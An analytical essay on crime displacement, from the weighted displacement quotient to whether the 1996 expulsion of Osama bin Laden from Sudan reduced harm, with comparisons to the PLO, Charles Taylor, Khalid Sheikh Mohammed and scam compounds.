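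Later research mostly supports Guerette and Bowers, with one large exception. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 65 studies of policing focused on small high-crime places, 27 of them randomized. Crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of 78 tests, and the surrounding areas were more likely to benefit than to suffer. The exception is *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), which reports a randomized experiment in Bogotá, Colombia. More policing and city services modestly reduced crime on the targeted streets, but in most cases the crime seemed to move to neighboring streets. A working-paper version ruled out a fall of more than 2–3% in total crime, but found suggestive evidence of a 5% fall in homicides and rapes.

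Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion. Drug dealing may fit this pattern. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), an evaluation of traffic-safety crackdowns in Fortaleza, Brazil, mentions four studies of drug-trafficking crackdowns that found displacement or other spillovers. *Low-rank bilinear autoregressive models for three-way criminal activity tensors* (2025), a paper on crime forecasting, describes an ongoing debate with findings on both sides.

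The averages therefore matter less here than the conditions under which offenders move. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, displacement depends on how motivated offenders are, how well they know the alternatives, and what opportunities those alternatives offer. A casual shoplifter will not cross town because the local store has installed cameras, but a career criminal might. Bin Laden was highly motivated, knew Afghanistan from the war against the Soviets, still had camps there, and had an invitation from local commanders. All three conditions favored displacement, even though most burglary-prevention projects do not cause it.

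### The weighted displacement quotient

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson, two British crime scientists, devised a way to compare displaced crime with the reduction that police achieved. It uses crime counts from a target area A, a surrounding area B where crime might move, and a control area C that the police operation should not affect. With 0 for the period before the operation and 1 for the period after, the *weighted displacement quotient* is

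WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) / (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Dividing by C adjusts for changes that would have happened anyway. Suppose burglaries in A fall from 100 to 60, those in B rise from 50 to 60, and those in C stay at 1,000. The numerator is 0.060 − 0.050 = 0.010, and the denominator is 0.060 − 0.100 = −0.040. The quotient is −0.25, so one burglary appeared in B for every four the operation prevented in A.

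The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives a companion measure, the total net effect, which expresses this as a number of crimes. It equals [A0(C1/C0) − A1] + [B0(C1/C0) − B1]. Here that is 40 − 10, so the operation prevented 30 burglaries overall.

A quotient above 0 points to diffusion, and one above +1 means the surrounding area gained more than the target. If burglaries in B had fallen from 50 to 40, the quotient would be +0.25. A quotient between 0 and −1 means displacement cancelled part of the benefit, and one below −1 means it outweighed the benefit. If burglaries in B had doubled to 100, the quotient would be −1.25, and the operation would have left the two areas with 10 more burglaries in total. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Be alert to unexpected benefits* calls such a result unlikely, judging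 by past research.

The quotient makes sense only if the operation worked in the target area. If burglaries in C had also fallen by 40%, to 600, the denominator would be zero, because the drop in A would match the general trend. There would then be no benefit for displacement to cancel. If crime in A rose relative to C, the quotient's sign would flip, and displacement would look like diffusion. Analysts therefore have to check the denominator before they calculate the rest.

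C is also hard to choose, because it should resemble A but lie beyond the reach of displacement and diffusion. If the benefits spread into C, the operation will look less effective than it was. Bowers and Johnson suggest either drawing two rings around the target and using the outer one as the control, or picking similar areas well away from the target.

There is also no good way to attach a margin of error to the quotient. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, recalls that a colleague who asked for confidence intervals was told "no, you can't". He proposed a statistic that adds and subtracts the counts instead of dividing them, with a separate control for each area. If burglaries stayed at 100 in the control for A and at 50 in the control for B, the result in the example would be −40 + 10, or −30. Random counts of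 independent events have a variance roughly equal to their average, so the variance of the result is about the sum of all eight counts, 570, and its standard error is about 24. The 95% range runs from 77 fewer burglaries to 17 more, so even a 40% drop in the target area would not prove that the operation had reduced burglary overall.

### Why one militant leader is harder to measure

The quotient suits burglary because burglars tend to work near places they know and there are many burglaries to count, but bin Laden's case has neither advantage.

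An expelled group has no natural surrounding area in which to look for displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing tells analysts to look wherever they have a logical reason to expect it, usually near the target but sometimes farther away. In the spring of 1996, that would have meant Afghanistan and Somalia, since American officials had discussed both. But al-Qaeda carried out its later attacks in Kenya, Tanzania, Yemen and the United States. A map of attacks would show almost none in Sudan or Afghanistan, before or after the move.

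A simple before-and-after comparison is bound to assign some attacks to the wrong period. Bin Laden's men began scouting the Nairobi embassy while he was living in Khartoum, more than four and a half years before the bombing. If an analyst assigned each attack to the country where bin Laden was living at the time, the bombing would count against Afghanistan. Sudan's count would drop to zero on the day he left, no matter what the expulsion had achieved.

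A control is just as hard to find. It would have to be a leader much like bin Laden, living in a country much like Sudan, whom nobody pressed to leave. Other militant groups can give a rough idea of what usually happens, but they differ too much to serve as a control, as area C does for burglary.

Bin Laden spent about five years in Sudan and another five in Afghanistan before the end of September 2001, and all three of al-Qaeda's major attacks in that time came in the Afghan years. This is weak evidence that the expulsion increased the danger, because if each attack had been equally likely to fall in either period, there would still have been a one-in-eight chance of all three falling in the second. Deaths are an even less reliable measure than attacks, because more than nine in ten of them occurred on a single day. If the authorities had stopped that one plot, the expulsion would look far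 less harmful, even though al-Qaeda would have had the same camps, money and freedom in Afghanistan.

For this reason, it is usually better to track capability than deaths. Before an actor is expelled, the states pressing for its removal could record its income, trainees and freedom to travel, and schedule repeat checks after, say, one, three and seven years. They could also write down what they expect it to do if it stays. That forecast might be badly wrong, but nobody could adjust it afterwards to fit the result. They would still need to follow Bowers and Johnson's basic rule of counting what happens in both the old place and the new one, and comparing both with what would have happened anyway.

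### "Where could he go?"

Host states can also use displacement as an argument against expulsion. On 8 December 1997, Taliban officials visiting the United States met Karl Inderfurth, the assistant secretary of state for South Asia. According to a cable summarized in the National Security Archive's *The Taliban File* (2003), a collection of declassified American documents, Inderfurth asked why they were giving bin Laden refuge. One of them answered that if they expelled him, he would go to Iran and cause more trouble. They also said that they had stopped his public interviews and blocked Iranian and Iraqi attempts to contact him.

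Other Taliban officials made similar arguments. In March 1997, Mullah Ehsanullah Ehsan, an influential member of the movement's inner council, told American diplomats that expulsion would solve nothing, according to a cable in the National Security Archive's *The Taliban File Part IV* (2004). "To where and how should he be expelled?" he asked, pointing out that bin Laden had already gone from Saudi Arabia to Sudan and from Sudan to Afghanistan. According to a May 1999 cable headed *Usama Bin Ladin*, Jalaluddin Haqqani, by then the Taliban's acting minister of borders, told an American diplomat that the Taliban had thought about sending bin Laden away, but asked where he could go. Haqqani suggested Iran, Iraq and Sudan, asked whether that would help the Americans, and added that leaving bin Laden in Afghanistan might be the best solution.

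The Taliban had an obvious interest in making this argument, but Ehsan was right that two governments had already pushed bin Laden out without stopping him. Clarke, who had no wish to help the Taliban, had a similar fear. The claim about Iran was shakier. The Clinton Library's guide *Usama Bin Ladin* cites a March 1997 article in The Muslim, an Islamabad newspaper, which said that because of American influence no country would take him, not even Iran. That was one newspaper's opinion, and Iraq's reported offer two years later suggests that he had at least one other option. Naming Iran was still useful to the Taliban because they knew that Washington disliked it as much as they did.

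The Taliban's argument also required bin Laden to be less dangerous in Afghanistan than he would be elsewhere, and the evidence contradicted this. Two months after the embassy bombings, their foreign minister was still saying that they had moved bin Laden to Kandahar "to keep a better watch on him". In December 1998 they let him give an interview, supposedly to renounce terrorism. He instead repeated his call to kill Americans and claimed the right to use weapons of mass destruction, according to cables collected by the National Security Archive.

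The Americans could avoid much of the argument over where bin Laden would go by making a more specific request. In January 1997 the embassy in Islamabad was still describing the request as one to "give up or expel" him, and "expel" left his destination open. By May 1999, the diplomat who met Haqqani was asking the Taliban to expel bin Laden to a place where he could face justice. The Taliban could not answer that request by pointing to Iran or Iraq, since the United States had now indicted him and was willing to try him. Haqqani replied that Washington had never proved bin Laden's guilt. Other Taliban officials said that Afghans would overthrow them if they handed him over, although one had told the Americans that very few Afghans wanted him there. If the Taliban's real concern had been that bin Laden would do more harm somewhere else, surrendering him for trial would have solved it.

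## Whether the 1996 expulsion was a success

In 1996 the United States asked Sudan to make bin Laden leave, but never asked it to hand him to an American court. It would be unfair to judge the expulsion only by whether he left or only by whether he stayed free. Four tests cover most of the debate, and they give different results.

| Test | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Did Sudan meet the demand? | It made bin Laden leave, but gave up neither information about his followers nor the three suspects |
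| Did he lose his haven? | He lost most of what he had in Sudan, though some of his men stayed, and he had a new haven as soon as he landed |
| Was al-Qaeda weaker, and for how long? | Yes, for about two years |
| Did net harm fall? | Probably not, though this answer is the least certain |

### The demand and the haven

Sudan expelled bin Laden about three and a half months after Carney raised the idea over dinner with Taha. It did much less about the written memorandum of March 1996, which asked for details of the fighters bin Laden had brought in. The D.C. Circuit (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington that heard victims' claims over the embassy bombings, found that Sudan had refused to share what it knew about al-Qaeda even when the United States specifically asked. Sudan knew a good deal, since its intelligence officers visited al-Qaeda's guesthouses, kept the local police away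 from the training camps, and escorted men carrying undeclared cash to Kenya past airport inspections.

If success means getting what was asked for, states can make it easier to achieve by asking for little. The United States asked for bin Laden to leave Sudan, and he did, but Sudan did not extradite any of the three suspects to Ethiopia as the UN had demanded.

Bin Laden's break with Sudan was also less complete than it looked. According to a declassified State Department paper quoted in Fitton's *New Information from Clinton Administration on Osama bin Laden* (2008), Turabi agreed to the expulsion on condition that bin Laden could return later. Turabi and Bashir hoped he would avoid publicity by using false papers and provincial airports. Fitton is very hostile to Clinton and runs Judicial Watch, the conservative legal group that obtained the documents, but he quotes this passage directly.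 It also fits reports that Turabi welcomed bin Laden for a visit in August 1997.

Some of bin Laden's men never left. The D.C. Circuit cites a December 1998 CIA briefing for the president about a bin Laden associate in Sudan who was sending materials to al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. The State Department's report for 2000 still described Sudan as a safe haven for al-Qaeda members. The judges found it hard to believe that Sudan had cut all ties in 1996 and then resumed them just after the embassy bombings.

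Bin Laden's companies may have survived too. *Aronow v. Republic of Sudan*, a 2023 ruling by a federal judge in New York, cites State Department reports that several were still operating in June 2000, possibly with the government's help in hiding them. The 9/11 Commission's staff thought he had left Sudan with practically nothing. Both accounts could be right if the companies had new owners, but the reports make his losses less certain.

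### How long he was weaker, and whether harm fell

The D.C. Circuit accepted that the expulsion "may have marked a temporary setback" for al-Qaeda. Bin Laden issued his public call to kill Americans anywhere 21 months after leaving Sudan, and his men bombed the two embassies less than 27 months after he left. Al-Qaeda was no longer weak by the spring of 1998, when it was assembling teams for two simultaneous truck bombings.

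One expert who testified for the victims thought the expulsion might have "accelerated the bomb plot". While bin Laden was in Khartoum, the United States knew where he was and could have punished him there for an attack by his African cells. Once he had left, the expert argued, al-Qaeda could arm those cells without fearing such punishment. This is possible, but the evidence is weak. Sudan did not attend the hearing, so nobody cross-examined the expert, and the United States did retaliate in Afghanistan, firing missiles at camps there within two weeks of the bombings.

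Al-Qaeda might well have bombed the embassies even if bin Laden had stayed in Sudan. The D.C. Circuit quotes testimony that most of the planning and preparation took place between 1991 and 1997, and the expulsion left the Kenyan cell in place. The bombings are therefore weak evidence about whether the expulsion increased harm.

The attacks of 2000 and 2001 are stronger evidence about whether the expulsion succeeded. Al-Qaeda prepared them while based in Afghanistan, where it had a large pool of trained volunteers, free movement, steady donations and the protection of the Taliban, who refused every request to give bin Laden up. In Khartoum he had been running out of money, and many of his hosts wanted him gone. If he had stayed there, al-Qaeda would probably have been smaller and poorer by 2001.

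Bin Laden might have left Sudan anyway, since Afghan commanders had already invited him. If he would have moved within a year, the expulsion only made him leave sooner and lose some property, and it may have slightly reduced harm. It seems more likely that the expulsion increased harm, but how much depends almost entirely on how long he would otherwise have stayed.

### Keeping him on the run

Nine years later, State Department spokesman Adam Ereli defended the expulsion in a New York Times article, *State Dept. Says It Warned About bin Laden in 1996* (Lichtblau, 2005). He said the immediate aim in 1996 was to make bin Laden leave Sudan. Above all, he said, American officials wanted to deprive bin Laden of a haven and interfere with his work, then keep him moving until there was a chance to "nail him". Ereli added that bin Laden was one of many threats at the time, and far from the most prominent.

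The expulsion disrupted bin Laden's activities. According to the Clinton Library's guide *Usama Bin Ladin*, a London monthly printed a statement in September 1996 in which he complained that he and other religious scholars had been pursued in Pakistan, Sudan and Afghanistan. But a month earlier he had announced that he had found a safe base, and he lived in or near two Afghan cities for most of the next five years.

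Keeping bin Laden on the run would have required continued pursuit after he left Sudan. Responsibility for him passed to the State Department's South Asia bureau, and diplomats told the 9/11 Commission that the region was a low priority. One of them said the United States had "no policy" on Afghanistan at the time. The bureau hoped that a share in the profits from a proposed pipeline would persuade the warring factions to negotiate, and some officials wanted to "give the Taliban a chance". The National Security Archive counts 33 American contacts with the Taliban about bin Laden before September 2001, none of which got him out of Afghanistan. If the aim was to have him expelled repeatedly, Sudan had been a much easier host to press than the Taliban.

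### The CIA's stroke of luck

Michael Scheuer, who led the CIA's bin Laden unit from 1996 to 1999 and appears in the Commission's report as "Mike", had a better argument. He saw the move to Afghanistan as a stroke of luck. The CIA had largely abandoned the country after the Soviet withdrawal, but its officers had recently revived old contacts there while hunting Mir Amal Kansi, a Pakistani who had murdered two CIA employees in January 1993. Scheuer told Lichtblau that many of the agency's operations officers expected a better chance to kill bin Laden in Afghanistan, because the Sudanese government had protected him. Sudan had in fact assigned 15 to 20 uniformed soldiers to guard bin Laden and other al-Qaeda members.

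By the autumn of 1997 the unit had a rough plan for Afghan tribesmen to capture bin Laden. The tribesmen first said they had tried to ambush him on the road and failed, but CIA officers suspected them of making the story up. The planners then turned to Tarnak Farms, his compound in the desert near Kandahar airport, which had about 80 buildings behind a ten-foot wall. CIA officers mapped it and worked out which house he was most likely to sleep in.

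The plan was for one group of tribesmen to overpower bin Laden's guards at night, seize him and hand him to a second group in the desert. That group would hide him for up to a month to disguise the American role, then take him to a landing strip the CIA had used when it captured Kansi in 1997. A CIA plane would fly him to New York or an Arab capital for trial. The agency rehearsed the operation four times and set the raid for 23 June 1998.

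Estimates of the operation's chances varied. Gary Schroen, the lead CIA officer in the field, thought there was about a 40% chance of capturing or killing bin Laden. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center told the attorney general and the head of the FBI that the chance of success was about 30%. Mary Jo White, the federal prosecutor in New York, left her briefing thinking there was no chance of taking him alive. Among the military's reviewers, one general called the operation too complicated for the CIA, while a senior officer on the Joint Staff said the military might have come up with something similar.

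Pushing someone to a more dangerous haven can reduce the expected harm even if a raid there has only a 30 or 40% chance of success. Suppose bin Laden would have done 100 units of harm from Sudan, where nobody could reach him, and that a successful raid in Afghanistan would have prevented all harm. With a 30% chance of success, the move breaks even if he would do 143 units of harm from Afghanistan if not stopped, because 70% of 143 is about 100. With a 40% chance, the break-even point is 167.

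But officials would also have had to approve the raid. If the chance of approval was only even, the overall odds drop to 15–20% and the break-even point drops to between 118 and 125 units. The calculation favors Scheuer's argument because it leaves out any harm in the two years before the raid and assumes that al-Qaeda would have been harmless without its leader.

On 29 May 1998, the CIA told its officers to stand down from the raid. Tenet later said that he alone had made the decision, on the advice of his senior operations officers. The order cited the risk to civilians and the tribesmen, and the likelihood of recriminations if bin Laden died. Berger had worried that if the raid succeeded, an American jury might acquit bin Laden, because he thought the evidence was still skimpy.

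Twelve days later, a New York grand jury indicted bin Laden for conspiring to attack American defense installations. The United States now had a charge to hold him on, although prosecutors might still have been unable to convict him. The indictment stayed sealed until November. By then Tenet had recommended holding off on covert action while the Saudis tried to persuade the Taliban to expel bin Laden for trial. Prince Turki got a promise from Mullah Omar, who did not keep it. The embassy bombings came about six weeks after the date set for the raid, so even a successful capture might have been too late to stop them.

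The CIA never again had a capture plan as detailed before September 2001. Gellman said in his 2002 talk at Princeton University that the military once came within about an hour of firing on a desert camp where an informant said bin Laden was. The camp turned out to belong to a hunting party from the United Arab Emirates' royal family. By early 2001 the United States had a drone that could carry a missile, but President George W. Bush decided in June not to deploy it in Afghanistan.

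The CIA was right that bin Laden was easier to reach in Afghanistan, but that did little good when officials would not accept a risky operation. Scheuer came to much the same conclusion, telling Lichtblau that "we settled for the worst possibility": bin Laden was in Afghanistan, "and we didn't do anything".

### The warning of July 1996

The best evidence that the expulsion was a mistake comes from the State Department. On 18 July 1996, two months after bin Laden left Sudan, its intelligence analysts completed a top-secret assessment. The Washington Times (2006) gives its title as "Terrorism/Usama bin Ladin: Who's Chasing Whom".

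Hundreds of Arab fighters were training in Afghanistan, and extremist leaders often met there. The analysts wrote that a long stay there "could prove more dangerous to U.S. interests in the long run" than bin Laden's time in Khartoum. They called the country an "ideal haven" for running his finances and attracting support. Keeping him on the run might "inconvenience" him, they wrote, but his network of businesses and associates "remains resilient", and he could still support attacks on American interests almost anywhere. According to a passage released in 2008, he planned to sponsor suicide car bombings against American targets in Britain, partly because the British government had barred him from the country.

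Scheuer called this "genius analysis". The conclusion was right, but some of the facts behind it were wrong. The analysts thought bin Laden had great wealth and his own plane, but he was short of money and had probably left Sudan on a leased jet. They put his stay in Sudan at three years instead of about five. They also suspected he had a part in the June 1996 bombing of the Khobar Towers, an American military residence in Saudi Arabia, though many other officials blamed a Saudi group acting for Iran. The analysts may have judged the danger correctly partly because they overestimated his strength.

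### What officials could have known

Fitton told reporters that the assessment showed this was "not a case of hindsight being 20/20". That is fair about what the government knew from July 1996 onward, but less fair about the expulsion, because bin Laden was already in Jalalabad when the analysts finished their work. Still, they could have written much the same assessment in April, since the camps and the extremist leaders were already in Afghanistan. American officials also knew before bin Laden left Sudan that he would probably go to Afghanistan, so they had enough information that spring to see that it was a bad place to send him.

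The July assessment came before the Taliban captured Jalalabad and Kabul in September, and before bin Laden became one of the Taliban's main sources of money. These changes did more than anything else to improve his new haven. The assessment does not seem to depend on them, which makes it more impressive.

Officials also misunderstood what kind of threat bin Laden was. The CIA set up Scheuer's unit in 1996 with a dozen officers to track terrorist finances, and had trouble finding anyone willing to run it. Fadl gave his account of al-Qaeda's structure a few months after the expulsion. According to the 9/11 Commission, the CIA's Counterterrorist Center was still calling bin Laden an "extremist financier" in 1997. Separating a man from his companies weakens a financier much more than it weakens the head of an organization with its own commanders, camps and foreign cells.

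In *Clinton Passed on Killing bin Laden?*, Miller compares criticism of the decision to asking why nobody shot Hitler in 1930. The comparison is useful when considering the September 11 attacks, which nobody could have predicted in 1996. But it is too lenient about the officials' role in the choice of Afghanistan, which their colleagues criticized within two months.

### The other options in the spring of 1996

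Sudan had the means to watch bin Laden. Its security officers guarded his house, and its intelligence chief later gave the Americans 300 files on him, according to a security source quoted by Asharq Al-Awsat. But the same services had protected his camps, and Steven Simon testified in the victims' case that Sudan gave the United States no information that might have helped it uncover the embassy plot.

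The best argument for leaving bin Laden in Khartoum is that he was losing money and friends there, but nobody knows whether that would have continued. Watching him would also have done little about the Nairobi cell unless the Sudanese had reported on it, and they had shown no sign of doing so.

Putting bin Laden in custody would have done much more than expelling him. An unnamed American counterterrorism official said that if the United States had been able to "roll up" bin Laden then, there would probably have been no September 11 attacks, according to the Mail & Guardian. That is plausible, since bin Laden raised the money and personally oversaw al-Qaeda's largest operations. But it was difficult to find a country to take him. The Americans spent ten weeks trying to persuade the Saudis and failed.

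The Saudis were more helpful in 1998, when Clinton made Tenet his personal representative to them on terrorism and Crown Prince Abdullah promised an all-out secret effort to get bin Laden out of Afghanistan. This suggests that a higher-level request might have achieved more in 1996. But by 1998 bin Laden had plotted an attack inside the kingdom. Even then, the Saudis had not offered to take him, and Abdullah planned to send him to the United States or another country for trial.

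The Americans also had some influence over where bin Laden went, since they had told Sudan not to let him go to Somalia. They could have objected to Afghanistan as well. The ideal destination would have been a country with a working police force and a government that wanted American goodwill, but there is no evidence that such a country would have accepted him. He was stateless, and Turabi was arranging his return to Afghanistan. Objecting to Afghanistan might only have kept him in Khartoum longer.

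Stopping the plane was the least realistic option. Open's *The twists and turns of the world's most expensive manhunt ever* says that the plane refueled in Doha, Qatar, while Khalid Sheikh Mohammed said it stopped in the United Arab Emirates. Open's account needs some caution because it also wrongly says that the Taliban welcomed bin Laden on arrival. It quotes the journalist Steve Coll as saying that the United States then had neither an indictment of bin Laden nor a plan for covert action against him. Either Gulf government would therefore have had to detain him on its own authority. Qatar had failed to hold Mohammed a few months earlier, even though the United States had secretly indicted him. It is impossible to say how either government would have responded to a request.

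Searching harder for a country to take bin Laden looks like the most promising of these options, mainly because the Americans seem never to have pushed for it at the highest level. But Sudan would have had to hold him during the search, and Turabi might have helped him leave before it ended.

### What Sudan got in return

Sudan received very little for expelling bin Laden. Clinton imposed a broad trade embargo in November 1997, eighteen months after the expulsion. In August 1998, American missiles destroyed Khartoum's al-Shifa pharmaceutical plant, which American officials accused of making chemical weapons for al-Qaeda. According to Dawn's *US ignored Sudan offers over Osama, says weekly*, David Rose claimed that Sudan had already arrested two suspects in the embassy bombings and told Washington about them. In 1999, analysts at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government research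 center, concluded that the strikes on Sudan and Afghanistan might prove to have "done more harm than good". The National Security Archive's *The Osama bin Laden File* (2011) includes their study.

Cooperation after September 2001 improved Sudan's relations with the CIA much more than its legal position. In April 2005 the agency sent an executive jet to bring Sudan's intelligence chief to Washington for secret meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Official Pariah Sudan Valuable to America's War on Terrorism* (2005). Yet Sudan stayed on the list of state sponsors of terrorism until December 2020, by which time protests and an army coup had ended Bashir's rule and a new government had agreed to pay $335 million to victims of the embassy bombings and other attacks.

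Washington had other complaints about Sudan during these years, including its human rights record, its civil wars and the other militant groups it sheltered. The penalties were not a punishment for expelling bin Laden, and some would probably have come whatever Sudan did about him. But Sudan's leaders had expected his departure to improve relations, and for years they mostly got new penalties.

### Liability for the years before 1996

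The victims of the embassy bombings sued Sudan in American courts. Foreign governments are normally immune from such suits, but American law makes an exception for a listed state sponsor of terrorism that gave material support for an attack. In *Owens v. Republic of Sudan*, the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether Sudan's help to al-Qaeda had legally caused the bombings. The victims had to show that this help was a substantial factor in the attacks and that the attacks were a reasonably foreseeable result.

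Sudan argued that it had broken the chain of causation by expelling bin Laden two years before the embassy bombings. The judges disagreed. They thought Sudan had probably gone on sheltering al-Qaeda members. Even if it had cut all ties, they wrote, the expulsion "did not undo the support" Sudan had already given. Sudan had let al-Qaeda recruit, train, meet more experienced groups and set up the East African cells that carried out the bombings. The court found no sign that Sudan had known about the embassy plot specifically, but ruled that the victims didn't have to prove it had.

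The ruling is weaker as history than as law. Sudan had not taken part in the evidentiary hearing, so the trial judge heard only the victims' side. The appeals court would have overturned his findings on causation only if the record lacked any adequate basis for them. The ruling therefore shows that a court could reasonably blame Sudan for the bombings, but a historian would apply a higher standard.

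*Opati v. Republic of Sudan* dealt with a narrower issue. The D.C. Circuit had thrown out $4.3 billion in punitive damages because the bombings came before the 2008 law that authorized them. On 18 May 2020 the Supreme Court ruled 8–0 that victims could seek punitive damages for conduct before the law, according to SCOTUSblog's *Opati v. Republic of Sudan*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Permits Retroactive Punitive Damages Against Sudan in Terrorism Cases* (2020) explains that the appeals court then had to restore some or all of the damages. The justices did not decide whether the expulsion had ended Sudan's responsibility.

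In December 2020 Congress restored Sudan's immunity from terrorism claims, except in the existing lawsuits over the September 11 attacks. In August 2023 Daniels refused to dismiss those suits, holding that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Sudan's support in the 1990s was a substantial factor in attacks more than five years after bin Laden left. He did not find Sudan liable, since a judge generally assumes at that stage that the plaintiffs' factual claims are true. Sudan appealed, but on 3 September 2024 another federal appeals court ruled that it could not yet hear the case, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Interlocutory Appeals and State Sponsors of Terrorism* (2024).

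### What other hosts could learn

A government already sheltering a wanted man could easily conclude from Sudan's experience that expelling him isn't worthwhile. In the earlier invented payoff comparison for Sudan's choice, a host that expected 6 points of relief did better by expelling its guest. A host that expects no relief scores −11 if it expels him and −6 if it keeps him.

The court rulings do little to change that choice. Under *Owens*, a host can owe damages for help it has already given, even if it later expels the guest. The prospect of a lawsuit may deter a government from inviting such a guest, but it gives a government already hosting one little reason to expel him, except to avoid further liability. If expulsion ended liability for past help, however, a host could help a group grow and then avoid damages by sending it to another country.

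The 2020 settlement had clearer terms than the 1996 expulsion. Sudan knew what it had to pay and that it would come off the list of state sponsors of terrorism in return, although it still had to face the September 11 lawsuits. In 1996 it had received only a memorandum on how relations could improve. The Americans were similarly vague with the Taliban. In September 2000 the US ambassador to Pakistan told a Taliban official that if the two sides could get past bin Laden, "we would have a different kind of relationship". By then Sudan, which had expelled him, had been under the American embargo for almost three years. The following February, according to the National Security Archive, the Taliban hinted that they might trade bin Laden for a specific concession, American recognition of their government.

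## What happened after other forced moves

Other harbored actors have also been forced to move, with very different results. The Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO), an alliance of Palestinian armed groups led by Yasser Arafat, lost two bases in twelve years. It became stronger after moving to Lebanon and much weaker after moving to Tunis.

### The PLO in Lebanon and Tunis

After the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, Palestinian fighters raided Israel from Jordan. By 1970 they were running their own checkpoints in the capital and defying King Hussein. That September one PLO faction hijacked several airliners and blew up three on a Jordanian airstrip. The king sent in his army, which drove the fighters out of the country by July 1971.

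Most of the Palestinian fighters expelled from Jordan regrouped in Lebanon, where the PLO already had a foothold. In 1969 the commander of the Lebanese army had agreed to let it run the Palestinian refugee camps and attack Israel from southern Lebanon. Like Jordan, Lebanon bordered Israel, but its government was much weaker. In May 1974 raiders from Lebanon seized a school in the northern Israeli town of Ma'alot, and more than 20 children died. That November the UN General Assembly gave the PLO observer status. Civil war broke out in Lebanon the next year, and the PLO came to run much of the south as its own territory, so five years after losing Jordan it had a better base than before.

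Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982 and besieged the PLO in Beirut. An American envoy negotiated a deal under which more than 10,000 fighters left in late August for several Arab countries. They kept their personal weapons but gave up their heavy ones. The leaders went to Tunis, more than 2,000 kilometers from Israel. Tunisia's government was firmly in control of the country.

The PLO did not recover its military position. In 1983 Syria backed a mutiny inside Arafat's own faction, and after returning to northern Lebanon he had to leave the country by sea a second time. Israeli jets bombed the Tunis headquarters in October 1985, killing about 60 people. PLO factions could still carry out attacks, such as the hijacking of the cruise ship Achille Lauro that month, but the organization no longer had an army on Israel's border. Residents of the West Bank and Gaza started an uprising in December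 1987, and the PLO leaders in Tunis had to catch up. A year later Arafat renounced terrorism and the United States opened talks with him.

It is hard to say how much of this the move caused, since the PLO had just lost a war and would have been weaker even if it had stayed in Beirut. The move also looks less successful when violence by others is counted. Two weeks after the evacuation ended, Lebanese Christian militiamen killed hundreds of civilians, and possibly thousands, in the Sabra and Shatila area of Beirut, which the PLO's fighters were no longer there to defend. Israel's occupation of southern Lebanon also helped Hezbollah grow, an Iranian-backed Shia movement that fought Israeli troops there until they withdrew in 2000.

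### Charles Taylor in Nigeria

Charles Taylor became president of Liberia in 1997 after leading a rebel army. He supported rebels in neighboring Sierra Leone who were notorious for cutting off people's hands. The Special Court for Sierra Leone, which the UN and the Sierra Leonean government had set up, charged him in March 2003. It published the indictment in June, while he was in Ghana for peace talks, but Ghana let him fly home.

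By then Liberia was under UN sanctions on arms, diamonds and timber, rebels were closing in on the capital, and President Bush was publicly telling Taylor to leave. Taylor resigned on 11 August 2003 and flew to Nigeria, whose president, Olusegun Obasanjo, had offered him asylum if he stayed out of Liberian politics.

Liberia's warring parties signed a peace agreement a week later. Taylor would have had more reason to keep fighting if his only alternative to power had been prison, so letting him go into exile probably saved lives. He settled in a villa in Calabar, about 2,000 kilometers from his old capital. The court's prosecutors accused him of meddling from there and of backing an attempt to kill Guinea's president in January 2005, but he never regained an army.

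In March 2006 Liberia's newly elected president, Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, asked Nigeria to hand over Charles Taylor. Nigeria's president, Olusegun Obasanjo, announced that Liberia was free to collect Taylor but did not arrest him first, and Taylor disappeared within days. Nigerian officers caught him near the border with Cameroon on 29 March, the day Obasanjo was due to meet President Bush at the White House. Taylor was in the custody of the Special Court for Sierra Leone that evening. In 2012 the judges convicted him of aiding war crimes and crimes against humanity and sentenced him to 50 years in prison.

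Taylor was handed over because the charges against him stayed open, Nigeria could find him, and Liberia got a government that wanted him tried. When bin Laden left Sudan, no American court had charged him, and he was going to a region whose rulers had invited him. Taylor's arrest may also lead some rulers who are offered exile to stay and fight instead, because they now know that Nigeria's promise to him lasted less than three years.

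### Khalid Sheikh Mohammed leaves Qatar

The United States did have an indictment of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed when it asked Qatar for him in January 1996, but he still got away. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Staff Statement No. 5*, he reportedly worked for a Qatari government agency. The FBI and the CIA feared that someone would warn him if they asked Qatar for help. They considered capturing him on their own but rejected the available plans as unwieldy and too risky. When they finally asked, the Qataris wanted a new plan that would hide their role, and he left before any plan was carried out.

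The 9/11 Commission's staff did not know whether anyone had tipped off Khalid Sheikh Mohammed. Unconfirmed information suggested that his nephew, Ramzi Yousef, had warned him in 1995 that the Americans were looking for him. He may have left Qatar for good in early 1996 because another man in the airliner plot had been captured in December 1995. If so, he might have left even if the Americans had never approached Qatar's emir.

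By mid-1996 Mohammed was in Afghanistan. He met bin Laden, who had just arrived from Sudan, and suggested training pilots to crash airliners into buildings. Bin Laden approved a version of the plan within about three years. After the United States pressed two separate hosts, both men had ended up in the same haven, where they could work together. Mohammed stayed free until he was caught in Pakistan in March 2003.

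### Scam compounds in Southeast Asia

Online scammers can move much more easily than an army because they can reach their victims from anywhere with an internet connection. In Southeast Asia, many of them work in *scam compounds*, guarded sites where workers, often victims of trafficking, cheat people abroad through fake romances and investments.

In April 2025 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) warned that police pressure was pushing compounds into other parts of the region. They kept reappearing in new business parks built for online crime, the agency said in a press release carried by Scoop, *Cyberfraud in the Mekong reaches inflection point, UNODC reveals*. Newsday reported that UNODC official Benedikt Hofmann thought the gangs were also expanding as "hedging against future risks should disruption continue". That would mean some were setting up spare havens before they had lost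 the old ones.

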